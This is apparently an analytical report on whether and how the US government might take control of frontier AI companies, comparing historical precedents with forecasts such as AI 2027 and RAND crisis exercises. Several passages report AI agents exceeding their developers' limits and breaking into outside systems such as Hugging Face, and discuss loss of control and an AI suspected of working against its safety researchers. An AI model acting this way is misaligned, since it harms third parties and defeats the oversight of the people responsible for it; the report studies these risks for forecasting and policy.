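The government created the atomic weapons industry. When the Army took charge of the Manhattan Project in 1942, there was no company to seize, and the military was the only customer. The Army spent about $2 billion over four years and used private contractors for most of the work. The chemical company DuPont, for example, built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for a fee of one dollar. TBPN Digest's *A short history of US nationalization* (2026) lists the project as a new government programme rather than a takeover.

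Congress turned this wartime programme into a peacetime monopoly. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The act gave a civilian Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that could produce it. It also revoked private patents on atomic weapons and promised the patent holders compensation.

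The secrecy rule in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went further than anything the government can now apply to AI. It restricted information about the design of atomic weapons and the production of their materials, regardless of who discovered it, so a private scientist's own idea could be secret from the moment they thought of it. The president cannot classify research that an AI company does with its own money, but Congress could use the 1946 act as a model for changing that.

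Congress later narrowed the monopoly, letting private companies own reactors in 1954 and nuclear fuel in 1964 but keeping weapons entirely with the government. Among the cases here, only the Atomic Energy Act created a peacetime state monopoly over a strategic technology, and Congress could pass it without expropriating an established industry.

### Radio and the founding of RCA

Radio was a young private industry when the government took it over. On the day the United States entered the First World War, Wilson used a 1912 law to give the Navy control of the country's radio stations. The Navy absorbed more than fifty commercial stations, closed the rest and made amateurs disconnect and seal their equipment, according to Janson and Yoo. The Navy also ended a deadlock among several companies that held patents needed to make good vacuum tubes. Franklin Roosevelt, then a senior Navy official,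 promised manufacturers that they would not be liable for infringement.

The Navy wanted to keep control of radio stations in peacetime. Ten days after the armistice, a House committee chairman introduced a bill to make that control permanent, and President Wilson supported it. But the Navy had offended both the large radio companies and the amateurs, and the committee was angry that the Navy had bought radio companies during the war. The bill failed, and the Navy returned the stations in March 1920.

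After failing to win support for government ownership of radio, the Navy helped choose the private owner. It did not want to return the industry to American Marconi, the largest radio company, which it believed was under British control. It therefore approached Owen Young, a lawyer at General Electric, about forming a new company. American Marconi transferred its assets to the new company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), in exchange for shares. RCA's charter allowed only American citizens as directors or officers and limited foreigners to 20% of the stock. General Electric and AT&T shared their patents with RCA, which created an officially approved monopoly. An antitrust settlement ended General Electric's control of RCA in 1932.

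### The computer and the transistor

The government paid for the first American electronic computers and later bought many of them, but it did not try to run the industry. In 1943 the Army hired the University of Pennsylvania to build ENIAC, a machine for calculating artillery tables, at a cost of nearly $500,000. Its two chief designers left in 1946 to start a company, whose first commercial computer went to the Census Bureau in 1951. During the 1950s IBM earned about $500 million from SAGE, an air defence network, and learned to build large computers at the Air Force's expense. Officials could influence what IBM developed by choosing what to buy, but IBM remained free to sell to banks and insurers.

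Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs invented the transistor in December 1947 with the company's own money. A week before the public announcement in June 1948, Bell Labs demonstrated it to military officers, who could have pressed for secrecy but let the announcement go ahead. The armed forces paid for much of the transistor's later development, and in 1956 an antitrust settlement made AT&T license its existing patents to most companies without charge.

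Military and space programmes bought essentially all the integrated circuits made in the United States in 1962, but only about 37% by 1968. The government's influence shrank because civilian sales grew fast. Frontier AI companies had large civilian sales before the military became a significant customer, so the Pentagon has never had as much influence over them as it had over early chipmakers.

### Communications satellites and COMSAT

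In July 1962 AT&T launched Telstar, a communications satellite that it had built at its own expense, and paid NASA for the rocket. Many in Washington feared that AT&T would extend its telephone monopoly into space. Seven weeks later President Kennedy signed a law creating the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company with exclusive rights to represent the United States in a global satellite system.

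The law reserved up to half of COMSAT's shares for communications companies and offered the rest to the public. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors, and the government bought no shares. A group of senators who wanted public ownership filibustered the bill for days, until the Senate voted to end a filibuster for the first time since 1927. In effect, Congress shaped the industry before it had matured and prevented the leading company from dominating it. COMSAT's special arrangements lasted until 2000.

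### Encryption

The government tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and mostly failed. It classed encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1993 it also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while the government held keys for investigators who obtained permission to listen. Customers had little reason to buy a phone whose calls the government could decrypt, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a Bell Labs researcher, showed that users could bypass the part of the design that gave the government access.

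The export rules failed because encryption software was easy to copy and foreign companies could write their own. Federal prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP, after the program spread abroad over the internet, but they dropped the case in 1996. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, which readers could scan back into a computer. American software companies complained that they were losing sales, and in January 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

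### The cases compared

| Case | War or peace | Private industry at the time | Type of control | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | First World War | Mature and congested | Government operation, with payments to owners | 26 months |
| Telephone and telegraph | First World War | Mature and still expanding | Government direction through existing managers | 12 months |
| Radio stations | First World War | Young | Navy operation or closure | About 3 years |
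| Seized plants | Second World War and the months before it | Mature | Temporary possession of single companies | Mostly weeks or months |
| Atomic bomb | Second World War | None | Government project using contractors | 4 years |
| Atomic Energy Act | Peace | Almost none | State monopoly | 8 years for reactors, permanent for weapons |
| RCA | Peace | Young | Private monopoly with limits on foreign ownership | About 13 years |
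| Computer | War, then peace | None at first | Research contracts and purchases | Strongest from 1943 to about 1960 |
| Transistor | Peace | Large parent company | Contracts, purchases and compulsory patent licences | Strongest from about 1950 to the mid-1960s |
| COMSAT | Peace | Just beginning | Private company under a special law | 38 years |
| Encryption | Peace | Growing | Export licences and proposed access to keys | About a decade, until 2000 |

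### How well the analogies fit AI

Frontier AI began very differently from the Manhattan Project. AI companies raised private money, hired their own researchers and found civilian customers before the government took much interest. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, or roughly $35–40 billion in today's money, and Anthropic raised more than that in a single share sale in 2026. IAPS argues that the government leads very expensive projects because it has more money than any private company. That reason is weaker for AI because investors are already funding it.

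People who favour the analogy can answer that it concerns the technology's danger rather than its origins. Congress created the atomic monopoly within a year of Hiroshima because it thought the bomb too dangerous for private hands, and it might come to the same view of superintelligence. The 1946 act does show that Congress can create a state monopoly quickly after a shock, but most of what it put under the Atomic Energy Commission already belonged to the government. To do the same with AI, Congress would have to take over or close some of the most valuable companies in the world.

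The railroads and the telephone network are better precedents for taking over an existing company, because both were large private businesses with civilian customers. Even so, compensation would be harder to calculate for an AI company. The 1918 formula used average income over three past years, a reasonable measure for railroads, whose earnings regulators already tracked. It would be close to useless for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, because investors value them mostly for expected future profits. Congress could offer a similar formula, but the owners would probably reject it and sue for far more.

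The triggers differ too. In 1917 and 1918 officials worried about congestion and strikes, and most wartime factory seizures followed a labour dispute. AI researchers rarely strike, so the nearest equivalent would be a company refusing to supply a model that the military could not replace, or failing to protect one from theft. Brewster, which the Navy seized for poor performance, is probably closer to these situations than the strike cases, but it was a single aircraft maker with the government as its main customer.

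Radio, like AI, raised worries about foreign influence. A 20% limit on foreign ownership like RCA's would not affect GIC's 1% of Anthropic, but it could prevent Gulf investors from building very large stakes in OpenAI. Such a limit would also be much easier for Congress to pass than a seizure.

The history of encryption rules is a good guide to only part of the AI industry. Anyone can copy a model once its developer publishes the weights, so restrictions on it would probably fail much as the encryption rules did. But OpenAI and Anthropic run their best models on computers they control, which is why the June 2026 export order could take Fable 5 away from its users within hours, something the government could never have done with PGP.

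### What goes with a takeover

The government took over existing businesses in four of these cases: railroads, telephones, radio stations and wartime factories. It did so during a world war or, in a few factory cases, in the months before one. Wilson carried out three of the four takeovers within sixteen months, under the same Congress and during the same war, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

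War alone has not been enough to make the government take over companies. It seized companies during the two world wars and the Korean War, when it was mobilizing much of the economy, but took over no industry during the wars in Vietnam, Iraq or Afghanistan. The 2026 war with Iran fits the later pattern so far. The Pentagon was using Claude in that war but chose to replace Anthropic with other suppliers. The Army had no such alternative to the railroads in 1917, when the government took them over.

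A single shock can be enough to prompt a government takeover for security reasons, even outside a major war. TBPN Digest points to airport security, where a new federal agency replaced private screening contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress passed the law within ten weeks and gave the government a year to hire its own screeners. The government took over the work but left the contractors as private companies. Taking over frontier AI this way would be much harder, because few people can do the work and the companies own the models and much of the equipment.

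Congress had passed the statutes for all three of Wilson's takeovers before he carried them out. It passed the radio law more than four years before he used it, and the railroad clause sixteen months before. Neither drew much attention as a step towards nationalization, and the railroad clause was part of a routine Army spending act. A forecaster should therefore look for similar clauses in defence bills, especially any that let the president take control of data centres or AI models in wartime. Such a clause would raise the chance of a takeover even if nobody intended to use it soon.

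The evidence for the other patterns is just as thin. Only one case supports the idea that Congress will monopolize a dangerous technology in peacetime, and only one supports the idea that restrictions fail once software has spread. The government arranged a private monopoly in two cases (RCA and COMSAT) and worked through contracts and purchases in two others (the computer and the transistor). These are also the famous cases, and adding technologies that the government hardly tried to control, such as search engines, would make every kind of intervention look rarer.

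The government did not generally buy the companies' shares in any of the four wartime takeovers. In 1918 a federal official was setting the railroads' rates and wages and deciding how they ran, so a forecast question about comprehensive control would have resolved yes, even though one about majority ownership would have resolved no. Forecasters using these cases to estimate the chance of hard nationalization should count control as well as ownership. They should also consider how long control must last, since many of the factory seizures would fail even a six-month test.

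## How national security pressure could lead to a takeover

The US government has mostly taken over existing companies during a war or shortly before one. People who expect it to take over AI companies in peacetime usually argue that AI will create its own emergency. In this argument, which we call the pressure theory, officials will at some point refuse to leave AI under private control as it becomes more dangerous and more useful to the military.

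National security pressure could come from fear of losing to China, the theft of a company's models or research secrets, a commercial model powerful enough to serve as a weapon, or an accident in which AI systems act outside their owners' control. Officials would respond to these differently, and in each case they could choose a measure much milder than a takeover.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

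Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known version of the argument in 2024, in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all intellectual work, by 2027 or 2028. He thinks such a project is necessary, but his main claim is that it will happen under any administration. He expects events to unfold roughly as follows:

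1. Models keep improving quickly. By 2025 or 2026 they solve problems better than people with doctorates, and by 2027 or 2028 AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work on a wide scale.
2. Scientists, executives and officials come to agree that AGI is close, as physicists once came to agree that an atomic bomb was possible.
3. Frightening demonstrations follow, such as a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon or one that hacks critical systems by itself. The discovery of Chinese spies in the AI labs may add to the alarm.
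4. Around 2026 or 2027, officials in the Pentagon and Congress begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.
5. The leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site.

Aschenbrenner does not think this requires literal nationalization. The labs might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the cloud providers. But Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, calls the plan "the largest peacetime industrial nationalisation in American history". The dispute is partly about what counts as nationalization. Aschenbrenner also expects the government to vet the researchers, monitor them constantly and limit their freedom to leave. That much power over the staff and their work would give the government close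 to comprehensive control, even if the shareholders kept their shares.

He supports the timing by comparing it to early 2020, when officials dismissed Covid until the crisis arrived and Congress then appropriated more than 10% of GDP within weeks. The comparison shows that the government can spend enormous sums in an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the government would take control of companies, because in 2020 it mostly handed out money, and it bought vaccines from companies that stayed private.

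The early steps in Aschenbrenner's prediction have held up better than the last one. AI agents did break into other organizations' systems in 2026, but by early December the labs had not merged and no government-led project existed. The prediction allows until the end of 2028, so it could still come true. But officials could agree that AGI is near and still decide that contracts, security rules and export controls are enough. If a forecaster gives each of the first four steps an 80% chance and the last step 25%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole sequence has about a 10% chance. Raising the last figure to 75% would triple the result, so most of the disagreement about the prediction should be about what officials do once they are alarmed.

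### Fear of losing to China

A new Chinese model or an intelligence report might persuade the president and Congress that China could reach AGI first. They might then conclude that American companies are too slow because they divide chips and researchers among themselves, and that a single government-directed effort would be faster.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for something close to this. The first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to authorise and fund broad multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give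 AI equipment a "DX rating", the higher of the two priority levels for orders under the Defense Production Act.

These measures are much milder than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The AI companies would get government money and faster deliveries, and would keep their owners and managers. The government would apply most of the compulsion to their suppliers. The recommendation therefore does not amount to support for nationalization.

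The recommendation also had little visible effect. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, objected on the day of its release that the Commission was calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence" about China. Axios (2025) found broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China, but Congress did not set up the programme. The Commission may have lost interest in it too. The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress* lists its top ten recommendations for 2025, which include a new agency for export controls and sanctions and a national goal for quantum computing, but no AGI programme. However, the Commission put one recommendation about advanced technologies, including AI, in a classified annex, and may have repeated the call there.

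By November 2026 the Commission was reporting that China still had significantly less computing power, mainly because of American export restrictions, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. It also reported that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. The Commerce Department issued a rule to stop them.

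So far, Washington has responded to Chinese progress by restricting China. The weakest step in this argument is the inference that the government should take charge of the American companies. While those companies are ahead, officials have good reason to leave them alone, since merging rival labs would interrupt their work for months. The inference would be more persuasive if China caught up despite the export controls, because officials could then no longer credit private competition with keeping the country in the lead.

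### The risk of provoking rivals

The most developed reply to the idea of an AGI Manhattan Project is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that China would not wait for such a project to finish. China would have reason to stop it because success could let the United States dominate China, and if the Americans lost control of the AI, China would be in danger along with everyone else.

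China would also be able to sabotage a US project. Hackers could quietly spoil a training run, and insiders could tamper with a model's weights. If that failed, China could openly attack the data centres' cooling systems or power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at the data centres. Burying them would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, without keeping out hackers or disloyal staff. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They expect any state that openly bids for an AI monopoly to face sabotage before it succeeds.

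The critics picture the project as a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily observe. The Commission proposed no such site, so their criticism fits Aschenbrenner's version better.

The problem with this reply is that a rival who fears superintelligence has little reason to care who owns the data centre. If OpenAI or Google came close to building it, China would have the same motive for sabotage and an easier target. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. Aschenbrenner treats the threat of attack as a reason for the government to step in, because only the state can defend data centres against another state. Still, a declared national race for dominance would alarm Beijing much more than a company selling subscriptions. That seems right for now, but the difference in alarm would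 shrink as the company's models took over more of its research.

For a forecast, whether officials believe a state project would be wise matters more than whether it would be. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials in a race might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. Officials willing to take that chance would probably accept a risk of sabotage too.

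Their own strategy would still involve the government heavily. It includes tracking every advanced chip, protecting model weights from spies, and keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. If Washington adopted it, a state project would become less likely and several of the partial controls that make up soft nationalization more likely.

### Theft of models and research secrets

In this scenario, a foreign intelligence service copies a company's weights or methods, American agencies find out, and the news reaches Congress. Officials decide that the company cannot protect its work. They take over its security, which gives them a say in whom it employs, where its staff work and what they may disclose.

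Aschenbrenner thinks theft is fairly likely to be a major part of the final trigger for a takeover. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their model weights. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner expected the labs to leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). That period ended in June 2026, and the government has not publicly justified any of its actions against AI companies by citing a stolen model. This is only weak evidence that nothing was stolen, because copying a file leaves the original in place and an agency that notices a theft may prefer to keep quiet.

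The weakest step is the one from discovering a theft to taking control. RAND's finding supports government help, but the government could help without running the company. It already vets staff and inspects buildings at private firms that make stealth aircraft. A takeover also couldn't bring back a stolen model, so it would protect only later ones. Officials would have a better case for control if a company had refused their help, or had accepted it and then suffered a second theft.

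### Weapons-grade capability in private hands

A company might release a model that turns out to be capable of serious harm. Officials would judge its safeguards too weak and restrict who could use it. If the restrictions failed or the company resisted, officials might take control of the model's weights or the company's research.

Hendrycks and colleagues give examples of what officials would fear. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 with sarin on the Tokyo subway, although its members had limited expertise. A similar group might make a lethal pathogen with step-by-step help from an AI model. Hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off together until the power surges burned out transformers, which can take years to replace. Defenders would probably be slower than attackers in both cases, because new treatments take a long time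 to develop and operators of power and water systems often cannot update old software.

The June 2026 order to Anthropic is the best evidence for this chain. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Pulls Back Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Models* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passed some queries about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, in fewer than 5% of sessions according to Anthropic. Anthropic had also tested these safeguards for thousands of hours with partners that included the US government. Officials still issued the order only three days after the release, even though Anthropic had let them test the model first.

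They then stopped at a brief restriction on access. Seizing the company would have achieved little if, as Anthropic claimed, other public models could find the same flaws, because the capability would still have been on sale elsewhere. To remove a capability from private hands, the government would have to act against every company that had it and stop anyone from publishing the weights of a comparable model.

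Pressure for a takeover would be stronger if only one company had a particular capability, especially one the military wanted. Aschenbrenner argues that officials will not let a chief executive command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, however responsible that person seems. A company can fix weak safeguards, but doing so would not answer the objection that a private person should not decide how such a capability is used.

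### AI systems outside their owners' control

In one possible accident, AI agents exceed the limits their developer set and damage other people's systems. Investigators trace the agents to the company. Officials conclude that it cannot control its products, and they order it to stop or put their own people in charge.

The last of these, an accident, is the weakest reason for a takeover. If nobody knows how to control the system, replacing the company's managers with officials will not make it safer, and a shutdown would be the more natural remedy. A takeover makes more sense if officials blame competition for the accident. Aschenbrenner worries that rival labs will race through the most dangerous period because any lab that slowed down alone would fall behind. A merged project could use part of its lead over China to solve safety problems, whereas separate companies would have to agree to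 pause together.

Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI that does AI research without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of a world-class AI researcher, each working at 100 times human speed. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think running the process at full speed would probably lead to loss of control, but they also expect states to find it very tempting, since the winner might gain a lasting advantage. More alarm in Washington therefore doesn't always mean more pressure in one direction, because officials who feared an accident would want the companies to slow down and those who feared China would want them to hurry.

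### The incidents and the response in 2026

By September 2026 such accidents had already happened. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Another incident that year involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its own agents, according to a Reuters report cited in Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. On 1 September OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework.

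The White House replied on 29 September with a one-page voluntary accord. Executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory agreed to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team check that the monitoring works, to bring in an outside auditor, and to have an independent committee of its board oversee these measures. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accepted that its measures might later become law.

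On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for artificial intelligence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its members also include Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force asked the president's science advisers to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual uses, and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The Force has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play in regulating AI, so its report is due about 1 February 2027, counting from the announcement.

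The Justice Department set up its own task force on 5 November to keep foreign states, international criminal groups and fraudsters from compromising or misusing American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The department is treating the AI companies mainly as potential victims. This is a plausible first response to theft, and it involves no government control over the companies.

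The government set dates for the accord when officials met the six companies again on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place and will "aim" to have held the first meetings of their board committees. The White House also repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

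### Whether the mild response counts against the theory

Supporters of the pressure theory can argue that these events were not serious enough to test it. Hugging Face is an AI platform rather than a power grid, and Medicare belongs to an ally. OpenAI itself assigned the "Critical" rating, which describes what Astra could do. On this view, the government responded mildly to warnings but would respond very differently to a disaster.

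This defence is reasonable, but if the threshold rises after every incident, no mild response can ever count against the theory. Aschenbrenner listed autonomous hacking of critical systems among the demonstrations that would change minds in Washington, and the 2026 incidents came fairly close to that.

A forecaster can make a rough estimate of how much the mild response to the incidents of 2026 should change her view. She might start with a 30% chance that such incidents are enough to make the government take control of a company within months, a 40% chance that only something much worse would do it, and a 30% chance that pressure of this kind never leads to control. The chance of a mild response would be perhaps 40% in the first case, since governments are often slow, 95% in the second, and 100% in the third. After the autumn of 2026, her three figures should therefore be 15%, 47.5% and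 37.5%. The probability that modest incidents are enough has halved, but the probability that this kind of pressure can lead to control at all has fallen only from 70% to 62.5%.

The order of events in 2026 is harder to explain with the theory. In June the government used compulsion over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. That month the president also ordered a voluntary system for examining frontier models before release, apparently because of their cyber risks. In September, after AI agents had broken into other organizations, the government did not use compulsion and accepted promises instead. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the autumn measures as a turn towards lighter regulation while safety concerns were still rising.

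The break-ins were more dangerous but drew the weaker response, so danger alone did not determine what the government did. Legal convenience explains part of the difference. The government could use an export-control letter to cut foreign users off from Fable 5, but it has no existing power suited to an agent that escapes during its owner's own test. Relations with the White House may explain some of the rest, since Anthropic was already in court against the Pentagon by June. Forecasts therefore need to account for the legal tools available and the company involved in each case, as well as national security pressure.

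To keep the theory testable, its proponents should also list, before the next incident, the events that would meet the threshold. These might include a confirmed Chinese theft of a frontier model, and an attack by AI agents that shuts down an American power grid or hospital network for days. If one of these happened and the government again responded with voluntary commitments, that would be strong evidence against the high-threshold version too.

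The accord's deadlines offer a smaller test much sooner. If a company misses them and officials do nothing, that would suggest the government is putting little pressure on companies to keep even their existing promises. If the Force recommends making the controls mandatory, that would suggest stronger pressure, although mandatory audits for every frontier company would be general regulation and still far from a takeover.

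## How the pace of AI progress affects the timing

The White House accord came 75 days after Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in. Whether that was quick enough depends on how much more capable AI became in the meantime. Faster progress gives officials more reason to intervene, because models become more dangerous and more useful to the military sooner. But it also leaves them less time to notice a change, choose a measure and carry it out, so faster progress does not necessarily bring a takeover forward.

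### Response time and warning time

Warning time is the period between the first good evidence that a capability is coming and its arrival. Response time is the period between that same evidence and the day a government measure takes effect. A measure can take effect before the capability arrives only if response time is shorter than warning time. Otherwise officials can still act, but on a company that already has the capability.

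One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. If that length doubles about every four months, it would grow about eightfold during a government response that took a year.

| Response | Time taken | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on Fable 5, after the model's release | 3 days | 0.02 | 2% |
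| Accord, after the Hugging Face disclosure | 75 days | 0.6 | 1.5 times |
| Court ruling as slow as the D.C. Circuit's on Anthropic | 200 days | 1.6 | 3 times |
| Law as quick as the Atomic Energy Act, after Hiroshima | 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| Law that takes 18 months | 18 months | 4.5 | 23 times |

Suppose officials recognize a dangerous capability three doublings before it arrives. If each doubling takes four months, they have a year, and a law that takes 18 months would come six months late. If each doubling takes seven months, they have 21 months, and the same law would be in time. The break-even doubling time is six months. By late November, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, had been in committee for about four months, or one doubling at the faster pace.

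Task length is only a rough guide to danger. A model that can complete tasks 23 times as long is not 23 times as dangerous, and a small improvement might make a model useful for a particular attack. Participants at a Federation of American Scientists workshop (2026), who included Representative Ted Lieu, broadly agreed that serious risks need not depend on any one technological milestone. Officials who wait for a company to announce AGI could therefore lose most of their warning time.

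### How fast task length is growing

The best-known measurements of the pace of AI progress come from METR, a research organization that tests AI models. METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the model's 50% time horizon. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024 and about every 196 days since 2019. Later estimates of the growth rate were lower than METR's figure for the period since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the length of task models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months, and Anthropic wrote in June that task length was doubling roughly every four months.

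These differences matter much more for an 18-month legislative process than for the 75-day accord. Over 18 months, task length would grow about 7 times at METR's long-run rate and about 71 times at its rate since 2024. Over 75 days, it would grow between 1.3 and 1.8 times.

METR's tests have also become too easy for the best models. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and an early version of Claude Mythos had already reached at least 16 hours. A correction in March had cut some recent models' values by up to 20%. The four-month figure therefore describes progress up to early 2026 reasonably well, but applying it to December 2026 means assuming that the trend continued.

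### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run exercises that show how people might advise a president when they believe time is short. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Players first learned from American intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading American company claimed to have already reached AGI and wanted direct government support.

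The players' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they thought AGI was. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required the government to bypass its usual procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China. How quickly an administration responds could therefore depend on which view its senior officials hold.

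Many of the measures players favoured would have helped the companies move faster. Players often called for investment and looser energy regulation, and they discussed giving labs access to classified data. The American company in this scenario was asking for help, so players had less reason to consider compulsion than if it had refused to cooperate.

*Infinite Potential*, a companion report by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), describes how the exercises work. Ten to 16 people spend two hours on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, with a facilitator playing the national security adviser. Smith and colleagues ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, with players acting as members of the National Security Council's top committee. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts.

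In the game Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the government learns that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out. Until then, players could not settle on a response, because an attack by China would call for military readiness, while a rogue AI would call for cooperation with China. They also noted that most AI expertise was in private companies, so the government might need the labs' help to analyse the agents. This is a reason to expect the government to work with AI companies rather than take them over in a very fast crisis, since seizing a company could drive away the experts it needs.

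Players in these exercises wanted plans ready before a crisis, which would let the government respond faster. Better monitoring would also give it more warning. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scenario about an AI-designed virus, run ten times with 119 participants. Players ranked biological surveillance and early warning as the most important capability to build.

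RAND's exercises are better evidence of how officials reason than of the odds of a government takeover. RAND had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios by autumn 2025. Girven, one of the researchers, says the goal is preparedness rather than prediction. Players face no voters, judges or shareholders, any of whom could slow or stop a real response.

### Government action in AI 2027

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published AI 2027, a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. AI 2027 expresses this speedup as a multiplier on progress in algorithms, the methods that turn computing power into capability. A multiplier of 3 means OpenBrain makes three months of progress in one month. In the scenario, the government becomes more involved as the multiplier rises.

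| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | Up to 2 | The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain |
| February 2027 | 3 | The president puts off nationalization and adds security terms to the contract. After China steals a model, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
| May 2027 | At least 4 | The contract requires security clearances for staff who work on the models |
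| August 2027 | 25 | Officials wiretap employees and plan how to use the Defense Production Act to give rivals' data centres to OpenBrain if the American lead is in danger |
| October 2027 | About 50 | After a leak about a dangerous model, officials join company leaders on a committee that manages OpenBrain |

In February the technology executives who advise the president persuade him that nationalizing OpenBrain would destroy what makes it valuable. Eight months later the government shares in managing the company. If each multiplier on the pace of algorithmic progress holds until the scenario gives the next one, OpenBrain makes about nine years of progress at the ordinary pace in those eight months, more than two-thirds of it in August and September. By the time officials join the committee, the company depends on an AI system that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them.

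In AI 2027, the government gains control of OpenBrain through the contract, without buying the company. OpenBrain accepts because it wants to stay on good terms with the president. As with the railroads in 1918, this might count as comprehensive control without majority ownership. In one of the two endings, the government goes further and combines the leading American AI projects to give OpenBrain more computing power, according to the short version of the scenario.

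Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain in a footnote that the scenario's dates show roughly the most likely timing, and that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. In July 2025 they moved their median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders back by about 1.5 years. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be about five times slower or faster than the scenario shows. At the slower pace, the eight months between February and October would stretch to more than three years, enough time for Congress to pass a law and for courts to review it. Progress five times faster would shorten those months to about seven weeks, so even a voluntary accord that took 75 days would come too late.

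By June 2026, the US government had already used compulsion against a company that resisted it, whereas in the AI 2027 scenario the Pentagon has done little more than sign larger contracts by late that year. The level of AI capability is therefore an unreliable guide to when the government will act, even if the scenario's technical forecasts prove accurate.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, also reduced OpenBrain's comfortable lead to only a month over two rivals. If a government takeover disrupted OpenBrain's research for more than a month, the rivals could overtake it. Officials who wanted to control the most advanced AI would then have to act against all three companies at about the same time, which would take more staff, more legal work and probably more political support.

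### What officials can see inside the companies

A company can use a model for its own research long before it sells access to the public. In AI 2027, only a few dozen officials know the full capabilities of OpenBrain's January 2027 model. British officials know less, because OpenBrain promised to share models with them only before external deployment.

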